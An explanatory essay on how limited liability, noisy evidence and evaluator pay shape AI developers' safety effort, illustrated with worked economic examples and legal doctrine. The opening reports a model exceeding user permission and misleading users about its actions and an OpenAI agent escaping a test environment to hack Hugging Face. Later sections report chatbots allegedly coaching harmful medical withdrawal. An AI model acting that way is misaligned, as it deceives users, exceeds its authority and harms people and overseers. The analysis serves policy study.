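# Incentives for safety effort by AI developers and evaluators under limited liability

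## The parties, their choices and the terms used

AI developers are companies that train AI models and release or use them. They decide how much to spend on making those models safe, and outsiders see only part of that spending. If a model does great harm, its developer can pay for the damage only up to the value of what it owns. Economists have studied this combination of partly hidden safety spending and limited ability to pay in other industries for decades, mostly in work on accident law, insurance and contracts. Much of the thinking about AI developers is based on that work.

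OpenAI faced a typical decision of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra as soon as October. But its own tests found two faults, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The model went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without their permission, and it misled them about what it had done more than GPT-6 did. OpenAI held it back. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement by the company's head of safety systems that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

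A delay like that costs the developer sales and gives its rivals time, while the benefit, a smaller chance that the model hurts somebody, goes largely to people outside the company. The developer may also ask an outside evaluator to check the model before release. The evaluator can run a standard set of tests for a few days or spend weeks looking for problems, and someone who reads only the final report may not be able to tell which it did. If the developer releases too early and the evaluator tests too little, the public bears most of the loss. OpenAI did delay, so developers already have some incentive to take care, but it is much less clear whether that incentive is strong enough when the possible harm is very large.

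### Who pays whom, and who sees what

Eight parties matter. The table uses "third party" as the economics of accidents does, to mean someone outside a deal who is harmed by it. Developers often use the term differently, calling their evaluators "third-party assessors".

| Party | What it decides | Where its money comes from | What it sees of the developer's safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How much to test, monitor and secure a model, and when to release it | Customers and investors | Nearly all of it |
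| Contractor | How well to do the safety work it has sold, such as attack testing or data preparation | The developer | Its own piece |
| Evaluator | How hard to look, and what to report | The developer, donors or governments | Whatever the terms of access allow |
| Insurer | Whether to cover the developer, at what price and on what conditions | Premiums | The developer's disclosures and the insurer's own tests |
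| Court | Whether the developer must pay damages or change its conduct | The public | Evidence from the two sides, usually after the harm |
| Regulator | What the rules require and when to enforce them | The public | Whatever the law or the developer lets it inspect |
| Customer | Whether to buy | Pays the developer | The product and published reports |
| Third party | Nothing | Receives nothing from the deal | News of incidents |

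The evaluator's row covers the most varied arrangements. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as cash or free use of its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

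Contractors and evaluators can also be the same company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as one of its evaluators. Tom's Hardware reported that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. An evaluator in that position has a larger financial interest in the relationship than the fee for one report. Even when little or no money is involved, developers choose who gets to examine their systems, which experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* saw as a threat to independence.

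Evaluators' access varies as much as their pay. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto its findings. Evaluators on the company's lowest tier get a narrow question to investigate and need approval to publish.

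OpenAI engaged four assessors in November 2026 on more restrictive terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them.

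Insurers often test a model by simulation before they write a policy, which makes underwriting a rough audit, and they can attach safety conditions to the cover, as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* explained. Friedman (2025) argued in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that regulators generally have less expertise and fewer resources than the companies they oversee. Some government bodies see models before release because developers let them. OpenAI, for example, gave American and British government institutes early access to its o3 model, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

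### Effort, evidence and fault

Safety effort means costly work that lowers the chance or size of harm. It includes testing, monitoring, security and delaying a release. Outsiders rarely observe the effort itself and instead see signals of it, such as audit findings, test results and incidents. These signals can make a developer look more or less careful than it is. For example, a careless developer may go a year without an accident.

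In July 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. The incident is a signal of OpenAI's safety effort, but it cannot settle on its own whether that effort was low, as Bonta argues, or the problem is hard, as OpenAI suggests.

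Economists use the term moral hazard for cases where a party takes too little care because nobody else can see how much care it takes and because someone else bears part of the loss. Both conditions matter, since customers, courts and insurers could pay for testing or demand it if they could observe every hour of it, and they would not need to observe it if the developer bore the whole loss.

The law has two basic rules for when an injurer must pay for the harm it causes, both defined in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008). Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a standard the court chooses, called due care. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

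For AI, the two rules differ mainly in what a court has to know. Under negligence, the court must find out what safety effort the developer made, which outsiders could not see, and compare it with what the developer should have done. Under strict liability, it needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people engage in. In the traffic example from *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), drivers who must pay for every pedestrian they injure will drive carefully and will also drive less. The equivalent for a developer would be training fewer risky models or releasing them to fewer people.

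Negligence liability also gives companies a reason to hide what they learn after an accident, because an honest investigation may produce the document that proves they were careless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect better in AI.

Besides legal liability, a party risks its reputational stake, which is the future income it would lose if others saw it fail. For a small evaluator, this stake may be worth more than anything a court could take from it, because an evaluator cannot sell evaluations that nobody believes. A failure that stays secret does not harm the party's reputation.

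### Two senses of limited liability

Lawyers and economists both use the phrase "limited liability", and they mean different things by it.

In law, limited liability protects a company's owners. If the company fails, its shareholders lose what they invested, and creditors and victims normally cannot claim their houses or savings. The company itself still owes the full damages, but it can pay only what it has.

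Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose work is hard to observe. The party who pays is the principal, and the party who does the work is the agent. In this field, limited liability means that every payment to the agent must be zero or more (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*). The principal can withhold a bonus after a bad result but cannot impose a fine.

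Limited liability can raise the amount a principal must pay for thorough work. In the survey's running example, the agent can do nothing, do moderate work at a cost of 1, or do thorough work at a cost of 2. Thorough work produces the best outcome five times in six, and moderate work produces it half the time. The principal does best by paying 3 for the best outcome and nothing for any other. The agent then works thoroughly and earns 2.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than its cost. This extra 0.5 is a limited-liability rent, the pay above cost that a party must receive to work hard when nobody can fine it for failure. If the principal could instead pay 2.5 for the best outcome and charge the agent 0.5 for anything worse, the agent would still choose thorough work, but the average payment would fall to 2 and the rent would disappear. Anyone who wants thorough work from an evaluator with few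 assets must likewise choose between paying the rent and accepting less work.

Limited liability has a legal and a contractual sense, and both cap what a party can lose. The legal cap applies when victims seek compensation after an accident, while the contractual cap applies earlier, when someone writes a contract to reward care.

A party that cannot pay everything it owes is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) applies the term to firms as well as individuals, and even a rich firm can be judgment-proof if the harm it causes is large enough relative to its assets. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. To show what a catastrophe might cost, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic,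 which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash would just about cover the hurricane damage, but less than 1% of the cost of the pandemic. The company's shares are worth far more than its cash, but their price would presumably collapse on news of a disaster it had to pay for.

Insurance does not currently close the gap. Hindustan Times reported that Munich Re, which insures other insurers, sells a policy that covers errors by AI models up to a limit of $50 million. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

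The liability ceiling therefore matters little to a giant developer in an ordinary lawsuit, because the developer can afford to lose. It matters when the harm is enormous, and for small companies it matters at much lower sums. For instance, many sellers of AI legal services are young firms with limited funds, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes them as a classic judgment-proof problem. Working out how far such a ceiling reduces care requires a formal model.

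### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

Those legal-service firms also limit their liability in their terms of service. Such a clause can bind a customer who accepted the terms, but not a stranger harmed by the service, who never agreed to them.

Customers can refuse to buy a product unless its price reflects the harm it does them. If a product does its average user $5 of harm, a user who knows this will pay $5 less for it, so the seller already bears the cost and gains by making the product safer. In 2010 Polinsky and Shavell drew the strong conclusion that the law should make firms pay only for harm to third parties, because the market already deals with harm to customers. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) summarizes their argument. A third party has no purchase to withhold, so Hugging Face, for example, could not have protected itself by declining to subscribe to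 ChatGPT.

The argument depends on customers who know the risk, and with AI many do not. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's own users, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They allege that the chatbot hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. Children do not take such risks into account when deciding whether to use a product. The states also allege that the chatbot has coached users to hurt or kill other people. In those cases the victim is a third party, but a customer does the harm. Such cases support Goldberg and Zipursky's objection to Polinsky and Shavell that customers and third parties may be very hard to tell apart.

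Many customers are businesses that build their own products on a developer's model. If the law makes the developer pay for accidents, the developer may simply charge those businesses more for access, according to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). In that paper's model, extra liability gives everyone a direct reason to invest in safety but also reduces the profits that would fund the investment, and either effect can be larger.

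### Five views and the questions that divide them

Writers propose five main ways to repair these incentives. Some would have courts make developers pay damages for the harm they cause. Others favor insurance and pooled capital, so that a party with more money backs the developer's liabilities and charges for the risk in advance. A third group wants government to license private evaluators, which US bills call independent verification organizations, to assess developers against a standard. Supporters of public rules want government to set the requirements itself and test models before release. A fifth group relies on reputation and private contracts, expecting customers and business partners to leave careless developers or write safety terms into their deals.

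The proposals overlap and are sometimes in tension. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, argues that the law must require insurance, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay. Some plans for licensed verifiers include a safe harbor, which protects developers that meet the standard from some lawsuits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that such blanket immunity would replace liability insurance with something cruder.

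Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether capped losses make companies less careful. If they hardly do, damages may be enough, and compulsory insurance would fix a small problem at some expense. The second is whether evaluators report honestly when the developer pays them, since licensed verification depends almost entirely on their honesty. The third is how much of a developer's safety effort outsiders can observe. Regulators, insurers, worried customers and courts applying negligence all need to see some of it. Strict liability requires the least observation, but it is limited by what the developer can pay.

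## How capped losses and noisy evidence weaken the incentive for safety effort

A developer's incentive to spend on safety depends on how much it would lose in an accident and how much the spending reduces the chance of that loss. A cap on damages reduces the loss. Poor evidence weakens the link between spending and loss, because a careless developer may escape blame and a careful one may be blamed anyway. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, credit the first analyses of these effects to Summers (1983), Landes and Posner (1984) and Shavell (1986). Shavell's model is the easiest to apply to AI developers.

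### The developer's choice under strict liability

In the model, a company chooses its safety effort x, measured in money. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as effort rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, H, and the company has assets, A. Victims cannot protect themselves, and for now the company has no insurance.

Society bears both the cost of the effort and the expected harm, so the best level of effort minimizes

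x + p(x)·H.

A developer under strict liability pays for the harm only until its money runs out, so it minimizes

x + p(x)·min(H, A).

If the developer's assets A are at least as large as the possible harm H, the developer spends as much on safety as society would want. If A is smaller, the developer spends too little. Society gains from more spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)·H = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the accident probability per extra dollar of safety spending x. The developer stops when the last dollar reduces its own expected payments by one dollar, or −p′(x)·A = 1. A developer whose assets are a tenth of the possible harm therefore stops when another dollar would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm.

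For example, a developer might be about to release a model that could do $10 billion of harm. Another $10 million of testing would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million, so society would gain $100 million for $10 million. But the developer has only $700 million. If it skips the testing, it expects to pay 2% of $700 million, or $14 million. If it tests, it expects to pay $7 million. Testing would cost it $10 million to save $7 million, so it skips the testing, even though it knows the risk exactly.

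The testing pays for itself only if the developer has at least $1 billion in assets, because 1% of those assets must cover the $10 million cost. Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, further increases in harm don't change that threshold. If the model could do $1 trillion of damage, society's gain from the testing would rise to $10 billion, but the developer's gain would still be $7 million.

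### Why negligence reaches smaller companies

Under a negligence rule, if the court counts the $10 million of testing as due care, a developer that tests owes nothing more, even if the accident happens. A developer that skips the testing still stands to lose 2% of its assets on average. It therefore tests if it has at least $500 million in assets, since 2% of that is $10 million. So the developer with $700 million, which skips the testing under strict liability, does it under negligence.

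Testing lowers the chance of losing everything from 2% to 1% under strict liability and from 2% to zero under negligence, so the same $10 million buys twice as much protection under negligence. Shavell proved a general version of this. Under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care, and above some point care rises steadily with assets. Under negligence, companies with few assets take the same care as they would under strict liability, but once assets reach a certain level, still below the possible harm, care jumps to the efficient level.

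The jump is easier to see when effort can vary. Suppose the chance of an accident starts at 2% and halves with each additional $10 million of effort. The best level of effort for society is then about $38 million, and the court sets due care at that level.

| Developer's assets | Effort under strict liability | Effort under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million | None | None |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
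| $2 billion | $15 million | $15 million |
| $4 billion | $25 million | $38 million |
| $10 billion | $38 million | $38 million |

Developers take full care under negligence if they have assets of at least about $3.7 billion, but under strict liability they need the full $10 billion. The smallest developer makes no effort under either rule. Meeting the negligence standard would cost it $38 million, while its whole expected loss is $14 million. It would have met any standard that cost up to $14 million, so a court may get more care from a small company by setting a standard it can afford than by requiring the ideal level of care.

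Court errors also weaken the incentive to test under negligence. In the earlier choice about $10 million of testing, if the court decides one case in four wrongly, in either direction, a developer that tests has a 1% chance of an accident and a one-in-four chance of being wrongly blamed for it, so its chance of paying is 0.25%. A developer that skips testing has a 2% chance of an accident and a three-in-four chance of being blamed, so its chance of paying is 1.5%. Testing now reduces the chance of paying by 1.25 percentage points, compared with 2 under a perfect court, and the assets above which testing is worthwhile rise from $500 million to $800 million. The developer with $700 million therefore skips the tests again. If the court is wrong more than a third of the time, the asset threshold is lower under strict liability than under negligence, so strict liability leads smaller companies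 to test.

Sometimes victims cannot identify who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from inability to pay, which earlier writers had treated as the same problem. The two problems need different remedies. If victims can trace only half of all accidents to the developer, the strict-liability threshold doubles to $2 billion. A court could offset this by doubling the damages for a rich company, but that would have no effect on a judgment-proof one, because the ordinary award already takes everything it has.

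Scholars disagree about whether negligence or strict liability leads to more care when the injurer's assets are limited. Shavell ranked negligence higher, but he assumed for convenience that care does not use up the assets a court could seize, as if care took attention more than money. That assumption does not fit AI testing, which costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence, partly because money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to take. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* credits this point to Beard, who described limited assets as a subsidy for spending on care.

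In the testing example, the subsidy is worth only $100,000, because a developer that has spent $10 million on tests has $10 million less to lose in an accident, and the accident has a 1% chance of happening after testing. The strict-liability threshold falls from $1 billion to $990 million, while the negligence threshold stays at $500 million. The subsidy hardly changes the developer's decision for rare catastrophes, though it could be important for frequent accidents.

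### Releasing models that are not worth the risk

The model also covers the decision whether to release at all. A developer that skips the testing expects to pay $14 million, so it gains from releasing any AI model worth more than that to it, even though the public faces an expected loss of $200 million. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it can never pay more than it has.

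A negligence rule does not correct this. A developer that has done its $10 million of testing owes nothing for accidents, so it releases any model worth more than $10 million to it. But $100 million of expected harm remains after testing, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the model's benefits exceed $110 million, including the cost of the tests. A negligence rule can therefore get a developer with $700 million to test a model properly and still leave it with an incentive to release one whose benefits are too small to justify the harm and testing costs.

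### Future profits as a reputational stake

An accident can also drive away a developer's customers. Suppose their departure would reduce its future profits by $400 million. Under strict liability, the developer now has $1.1 billion at stake. Testing saves it 1% of that, or $11 million, so the $10 million of effort is worthwhile again. Testing would break even if the lost future profits were $300 million.

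A dollar of lost profit gives a company the same incentive as a dollar of damages, although it compensates no victim. The $400 million must not already be counted in the company's assets. If A is the company's market value, which is mostly investors' estimate of its future profits, adding those profits to A counts them twice.

If customers learn who was responsible in only half of all accidents, the $400 million counts as $200 million, and testing saves the developer only $9 million, so it skips the tests. Competition can also weaken the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research on consumer products which finds that reputation does less for safety when there are more rivals or when their products are more alike. Such competition also tends to reduce profits, which leaves the developer with less future profit to lose.

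### Paying an evaluator that nobody can fine

Suppose an evaluator can either examine a model thoroughly at a cost of 1 or write a plausible report without real work at no cost. The payer cannot tell which it did. Later evidence, such as another laboratory's tests or the model's behavior in use, confirms the report with probability 0.9 if the evaluator made the effort and 0.6 if it did not, because a guess is often right.

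Call the cost c and the two chances q1 and q0. If the evaluator has no assets, the harshest available contract pays a bonus when the evidence confirms the report and nothing otherwise. Effort raises the chance of the bonus by q1 − q0, so the bonus must be at least

c / (q1 − q0) = 1 / 0.3 = 3.33.

A careful evaluator receives the bonus nine times in ten and earns 3 on average. Its effort costs 1, so it keeps a limited-liability rent of 2. The rent is that large because an evaluator that did nothing would still receive the bonus six times in ten and earn 2 on average, and the payer has to make careful work at least as attractive as doing nothing.

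Fines would remove the rent. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives the best contract with and without fines for an operator who chooses between a cheap and a costly way of running a system such as a power grid. Applied to a risk-neutral evaluator, one that cares only about its average income, the paper's formula gives a payment of 1.33 if the evidence confirms the report and a fine of 2 if it does not. The evaluator then earns 1 on average, which just covers its cost. Limited liability raises both payments by 2, so the gap between them is 3.33 with or without fines.

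The rent can prevent thorough evaluations. A payer who gets nothing from an empty report will buy a thorough one only if it is worth at least 3 to them, even though the work costs 1. Such a payer would not order a thorough evaluation worth 2, although it would make everyone better off.

### How the quality of evidence changes the price

The rent falls quickly as the evidence gets better at exposing careless reports. If q0 drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the bonus falls to 1.67, average pay to 1.5 and the rent to 0.5. In general the rent is c·q0/(q1 − q0), so it depends heavily on q0, the chance that a careless report goes undetected. The table compares four kinds of evidence, with effort always costing 1.

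| Evidence | Confirms after effort | Confirms without effort | Bonus | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Better at exposing careless work | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Never rejects careful work | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accident record only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

The change in the third row protects careful evaluators from bad luck, which is fairer to them but saves the payer only 0.5. The better evidence in the second row saves the payer 1.5, so it is worth paying up to that much for it per report.

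The last row uses the accident chances from the testing example, where effort cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. A payer who waits to see whether the model causes a catastrophe learns almost nothing about effort, since a catastrophe is unlikely either way. To motivate $10 million of testing, the bonus would have to be $1 billion. A developer needed the same amount in assets before strict liability made it test, because in both cases the amount at stake, multiplied by the change in the chance of losing it, has to cover the cost of the effort.

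In *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues look for the best contract when effort reduces large, infrequent losses that the agent cannot pay for. Under their contract, the agent gets paid only after a long enough period without a loss, and a loss suspends payment. If bad results accumulate, the business shrinks. Deferred pay gives the agent something to lose, even though it started with nothing. The drawback for AI is that a developer may replace a model long before its safety record is very informative.

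### When reputation replaces the fine

A reputational stake can replace the missing fine. Suppose an evaluator loses future income worth 2 whenever the evidence contradicts its report. The necessary gap is still 3.33, but the reputational loss now provides 2 of it, so a bonus of 1.33 is enough. Average pay falls from 3 to 1.2, which covers the effort and the 0.2 that even a careful evaluator expects to lose through bad luck, and leaves no rent. A fine would be slightly better for the payer, lowering average pay to 1. The payer would collect the fine, but it receives nothing when the evaluator loses future income.

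An evaluator with a stake of 3.33 or more works hard for a flat fee. OpenAI says it pays its outside assessors the same whatever they find. If the fee also doesn't depend on whether their findings are later confirmed, the incentive to be thorough has to come from reputation or the assessors' own principles.

Reputation gives an evaluator a stake in its work only if it would lose something by losing future contracts. It must expect to earn more than its costs on later work, or value that work for other reasons, as a nonprofit might. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen 2005) treats a similar arrangement in employment, the efficiency wage, as a way to motivate effort by paying enough to make the job worth keeping. If every client relied on the evaluator's reputation to push its pay down to cost, the reputation would soon be worth nothing. So reputation can remove the rent, or pay above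 cost, from any one contract only if some rent remains in the others.

The evaluator's rent also weakens the developer's incentive to test. Suppose the developer in the testing example cannot do the $10 million of testing itself and must hire a contractor on the original terms. The contractor costs $30 million on average, so under strict liability the testing is worthwhile only for developers with assets of at least $3 billion, up from $1 billion. With the better evidence, the price falls to $15 million and the threshold to $1.5 billion. With the original evidence and a contractor that has a reputational stake of $20 million, the price is $12 million and the threshold is $1.2 billion. Society gains $100 million from the testing, far more than any of these prices.

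### Which evidence belongs in a contract

Precise evidence saves money in these examples because liability is limited. If the payer could fine a risk-neutral evaluator freely, average pay would be 1 whether q0 was 0.6 or 0.3. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed more generally that monitoring brings no gain if the agent is risk neutral. In their setting, the agent can take on all the gains and losses itself, which economists call selling the firm to the agent, but a party without assets cannot do this.

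The best-known result about evidence comes from Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), which studies agents that dislike risk. Its informativeness principle holds that an extra signal improves a contract if and only if it reveals something about effort that the outcome does not already reveal (in statistical terms, if the outcome is not a sufficient statistic for effort). The payer can gain by giving such a signal a small weight, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect.

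Holmström illustrated this with a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The best contract pays more if an inspection shows that the failed part was outside the repairman's control than if it was one he looked after. The equivalent for an AI incident would be finding out whether the model failed in a way the tests should have caught or a customer had switched off the safeguards.

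Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, found that the principle can fail if the agent cannot pay fines. In their example, a good outcome is 8/3 times as likely after high effort as after low effort, regardless of the value of the extra signal. After a bad outcome, the signal is informative about effort, but the agent is already getting nothing and the payer cannot take away any more, so the best contract ignores the signal. They conclude that after a catastrophe there may be no point in investigating whether the manager was lazy or unlucky.

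That conclusion does not carry over easily to AI accidents, because it requires the catastrophe to be such strong evidence of low effort that no later finding could outweigh it. In the testing example, an accident is only twice as likely without the tests as with them. A court that is right three times in four is three times as likely to clear a developer that tested as one that did not. An accident followed by a finding of due care is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the developer tested, which makes it evidence of effort, while a year without an accident is almost no evidence either way. The investigation is useful because it lets careful developers keep their assets.

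The likelihood ratio used in these comparisons is the chance of seeing the evidence after effort divided by the chance of seeing it without effort. Under limited liability, payments should be made when the evidence with the highest ratio appears. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) finds that contracts based on likelihood ratios are also best for buying AI services, where the provider's effort is hidden and the customer may stop after any number of uses.

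Innes (1990) models a financing contract in which neither side can lose more than it has. Both sides are risk neutral, and the entrepreneur's effort makes high profits more likely. The best contract gives the entrepreneur all the profits if they exceed a threshold and nothing otherwise, because very high profits are the strongest evidence of effort.

Georgiadis explains in *Module 7*, a set of lecture notes on credit markets, that that contract invites tampering. The investor gets nothing once profits pass the threshold, and so would gain by sabotaging a project that was on course to pass it. An entrepreneur whose profits were just short of the threshold could secretly borrow enough to cross it. Innes therefore added the condition that neither side's payment may fall as profits rise. The best contract is then ordinary debt, in which the investor takes profits up to a fixed amount and the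 entrepreneur keeps the rest.

Debt of this kind strongly rewards a developer's owners for success. But if the company can't pay the fixed amount, they get nothing, whether it falls slightly short or also ruins thousands of other people. Innes's result concerns effort that raises profits, and that effort may not reduce harm to outsiders. His point about tampering does apply to evaluators, because a developer that owes an evaluator a bonus only if later evidence confirms the evaluator's report could save money by refusing the access needed to produce that evidence.

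### The assumptions that matter most

The developer and evaluator calculations both assume risk neutrality. This is a reasonable approximation for the developer, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies, and Shavell's main results also hold for risk-averse companies. It fits a small evaluator less well, because one that relies on a few contracts a year would want extra pay to accept a fee of either 3.33 or nothing. The figures above therefore understate the price of its effort. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, treat this cost of risk and the limited-liability rent as separate trade-offs, and a small evaluator with few assets would face both.

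The examples also give each party a single task. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes how Holmström's work moved from narrow models of performance pay to employees with many tasks, where rewarding easily measured work can draw effort away from the rest. An evaluator has at least two tasks, finding out the truth and reporting it. *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?* (Malcomson, 2010) comes closer to this case because its managers gather costly information before making a decision. In the simple contract above, the evaluator chooses how hard to look but not what to report. If most models turn out to be safe, an evaluator paid for confirmed reports could call every model safe and collect most of its bonuses.

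The least realistic assumption for AI is that everyone knows the probabilities. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) calls such shared knowledge a strong and often impractical assumption, and it is especially doubtful for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Even a small error can remove the evaluator's incentive to make an effort. If careless reports pass with probability 0.65 but the payer believes it is 0.6, the bonus of 3.33 gives the evaluator an expected gain of only 0.83 from effort that costs 1. The developer's choice is just as sensitive. If it believes accidents are a tenth as likely as they really are, so that testing seems to cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, it will test only if it has at least $10 billion at stake. Overconfidence can therefore discourage testing in the same way as a shortage of assets, even at a richer company.

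Dütting and colleagues recommend simpler contracts for this reason. A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of the work's value to the payer. Under a broad range of assumptions, it guarantees the payer the best worst-case outcome when the payer does not know everything the agent could do. In their running example, the best linear contract leaves the payer with 3, compared with 3.5 under the ideal contract. But a linear contract requires a measurable gain to share, and the value of a safety evaluation is mostly the harm it prevents.

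## The case for damages awarded by courts

A developer can usually estimate its own risks better than anyone else can, though it may still be wrong. It ran the tests, saw failures that never reached the public and has some idea what another month of work might find. If it must pay for the harm its models do, it has a reason to use that knowledge. In the earlier example, a regulator would need to know that the extra $10 million of testing halves the risk of a $10 billion accident before it could sensibly require the testing, but a court applying strict liability would not. The developer can pick the cheapest precaution, and the government does not have to write technical rules that the next model may make obsolete.

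This argument appeals to politicians who disagree about much else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants new AI laws that the White House opposes, predicted that developers would pay more attention to how they train their agents if they faced liability, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

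*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) gives the argument a formal basis. In its model, a professional such as a doctor relies on an AI system, and nobody else can see how much the developer invested in accuracy. Only the prospect of liability then motivates the developer to invest. But if the developer pays for every mistake, the doctor has less reason to check the system's answers. The paper finds that the doctor should be liable only if liability leads the doctor to check and the checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to need little checking, liability should move to the developer.

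### What a claimant must prove

Courts can apply existing doctrines to AI without waiting for a new statute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the common law is flexible enough to do this, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But each doctrine requires a claimant to prove something that is hard to prove about AI.

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Following industry custom is not a complete defense. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, reasonable care could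 include $10 million of testing that prevents $100 million of expected harm, even if no other developer does such testing. Kierans and colleagues add that courts can already use voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of what is reasonable.

The claimant still has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Not building the model generally doesn't count. The company holds most of the evidence, so the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, calls proving negligence or a defect an impossible burden for victims of a catastrophe.

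Some claimants have found evidence in public documents. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from seizure medication over 25 days. Her parents' lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they argue in the complaint, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model.

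Causation is also hard to prove, because a person usually acts between the model's answer and the injury. California law bars AI companies from arguing as a defense that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, according to a complaint over a fatal overdose described in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

A product liability claim concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct. The claimant must show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm. Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is the claim in *Raine*, a case described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would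 have avoided the harm. This second test requires much the same comparison of costs and risks as negligence, so the claimant may again need the developer's internal records.

Product liability law does not cover services, so a chatbot must first count as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". Even if courts reject that description, a model that changes after release has no fixed design to examine, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out, and several companies may have shaped its behavior. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would classify the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where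 someone else has substantially altered the model.

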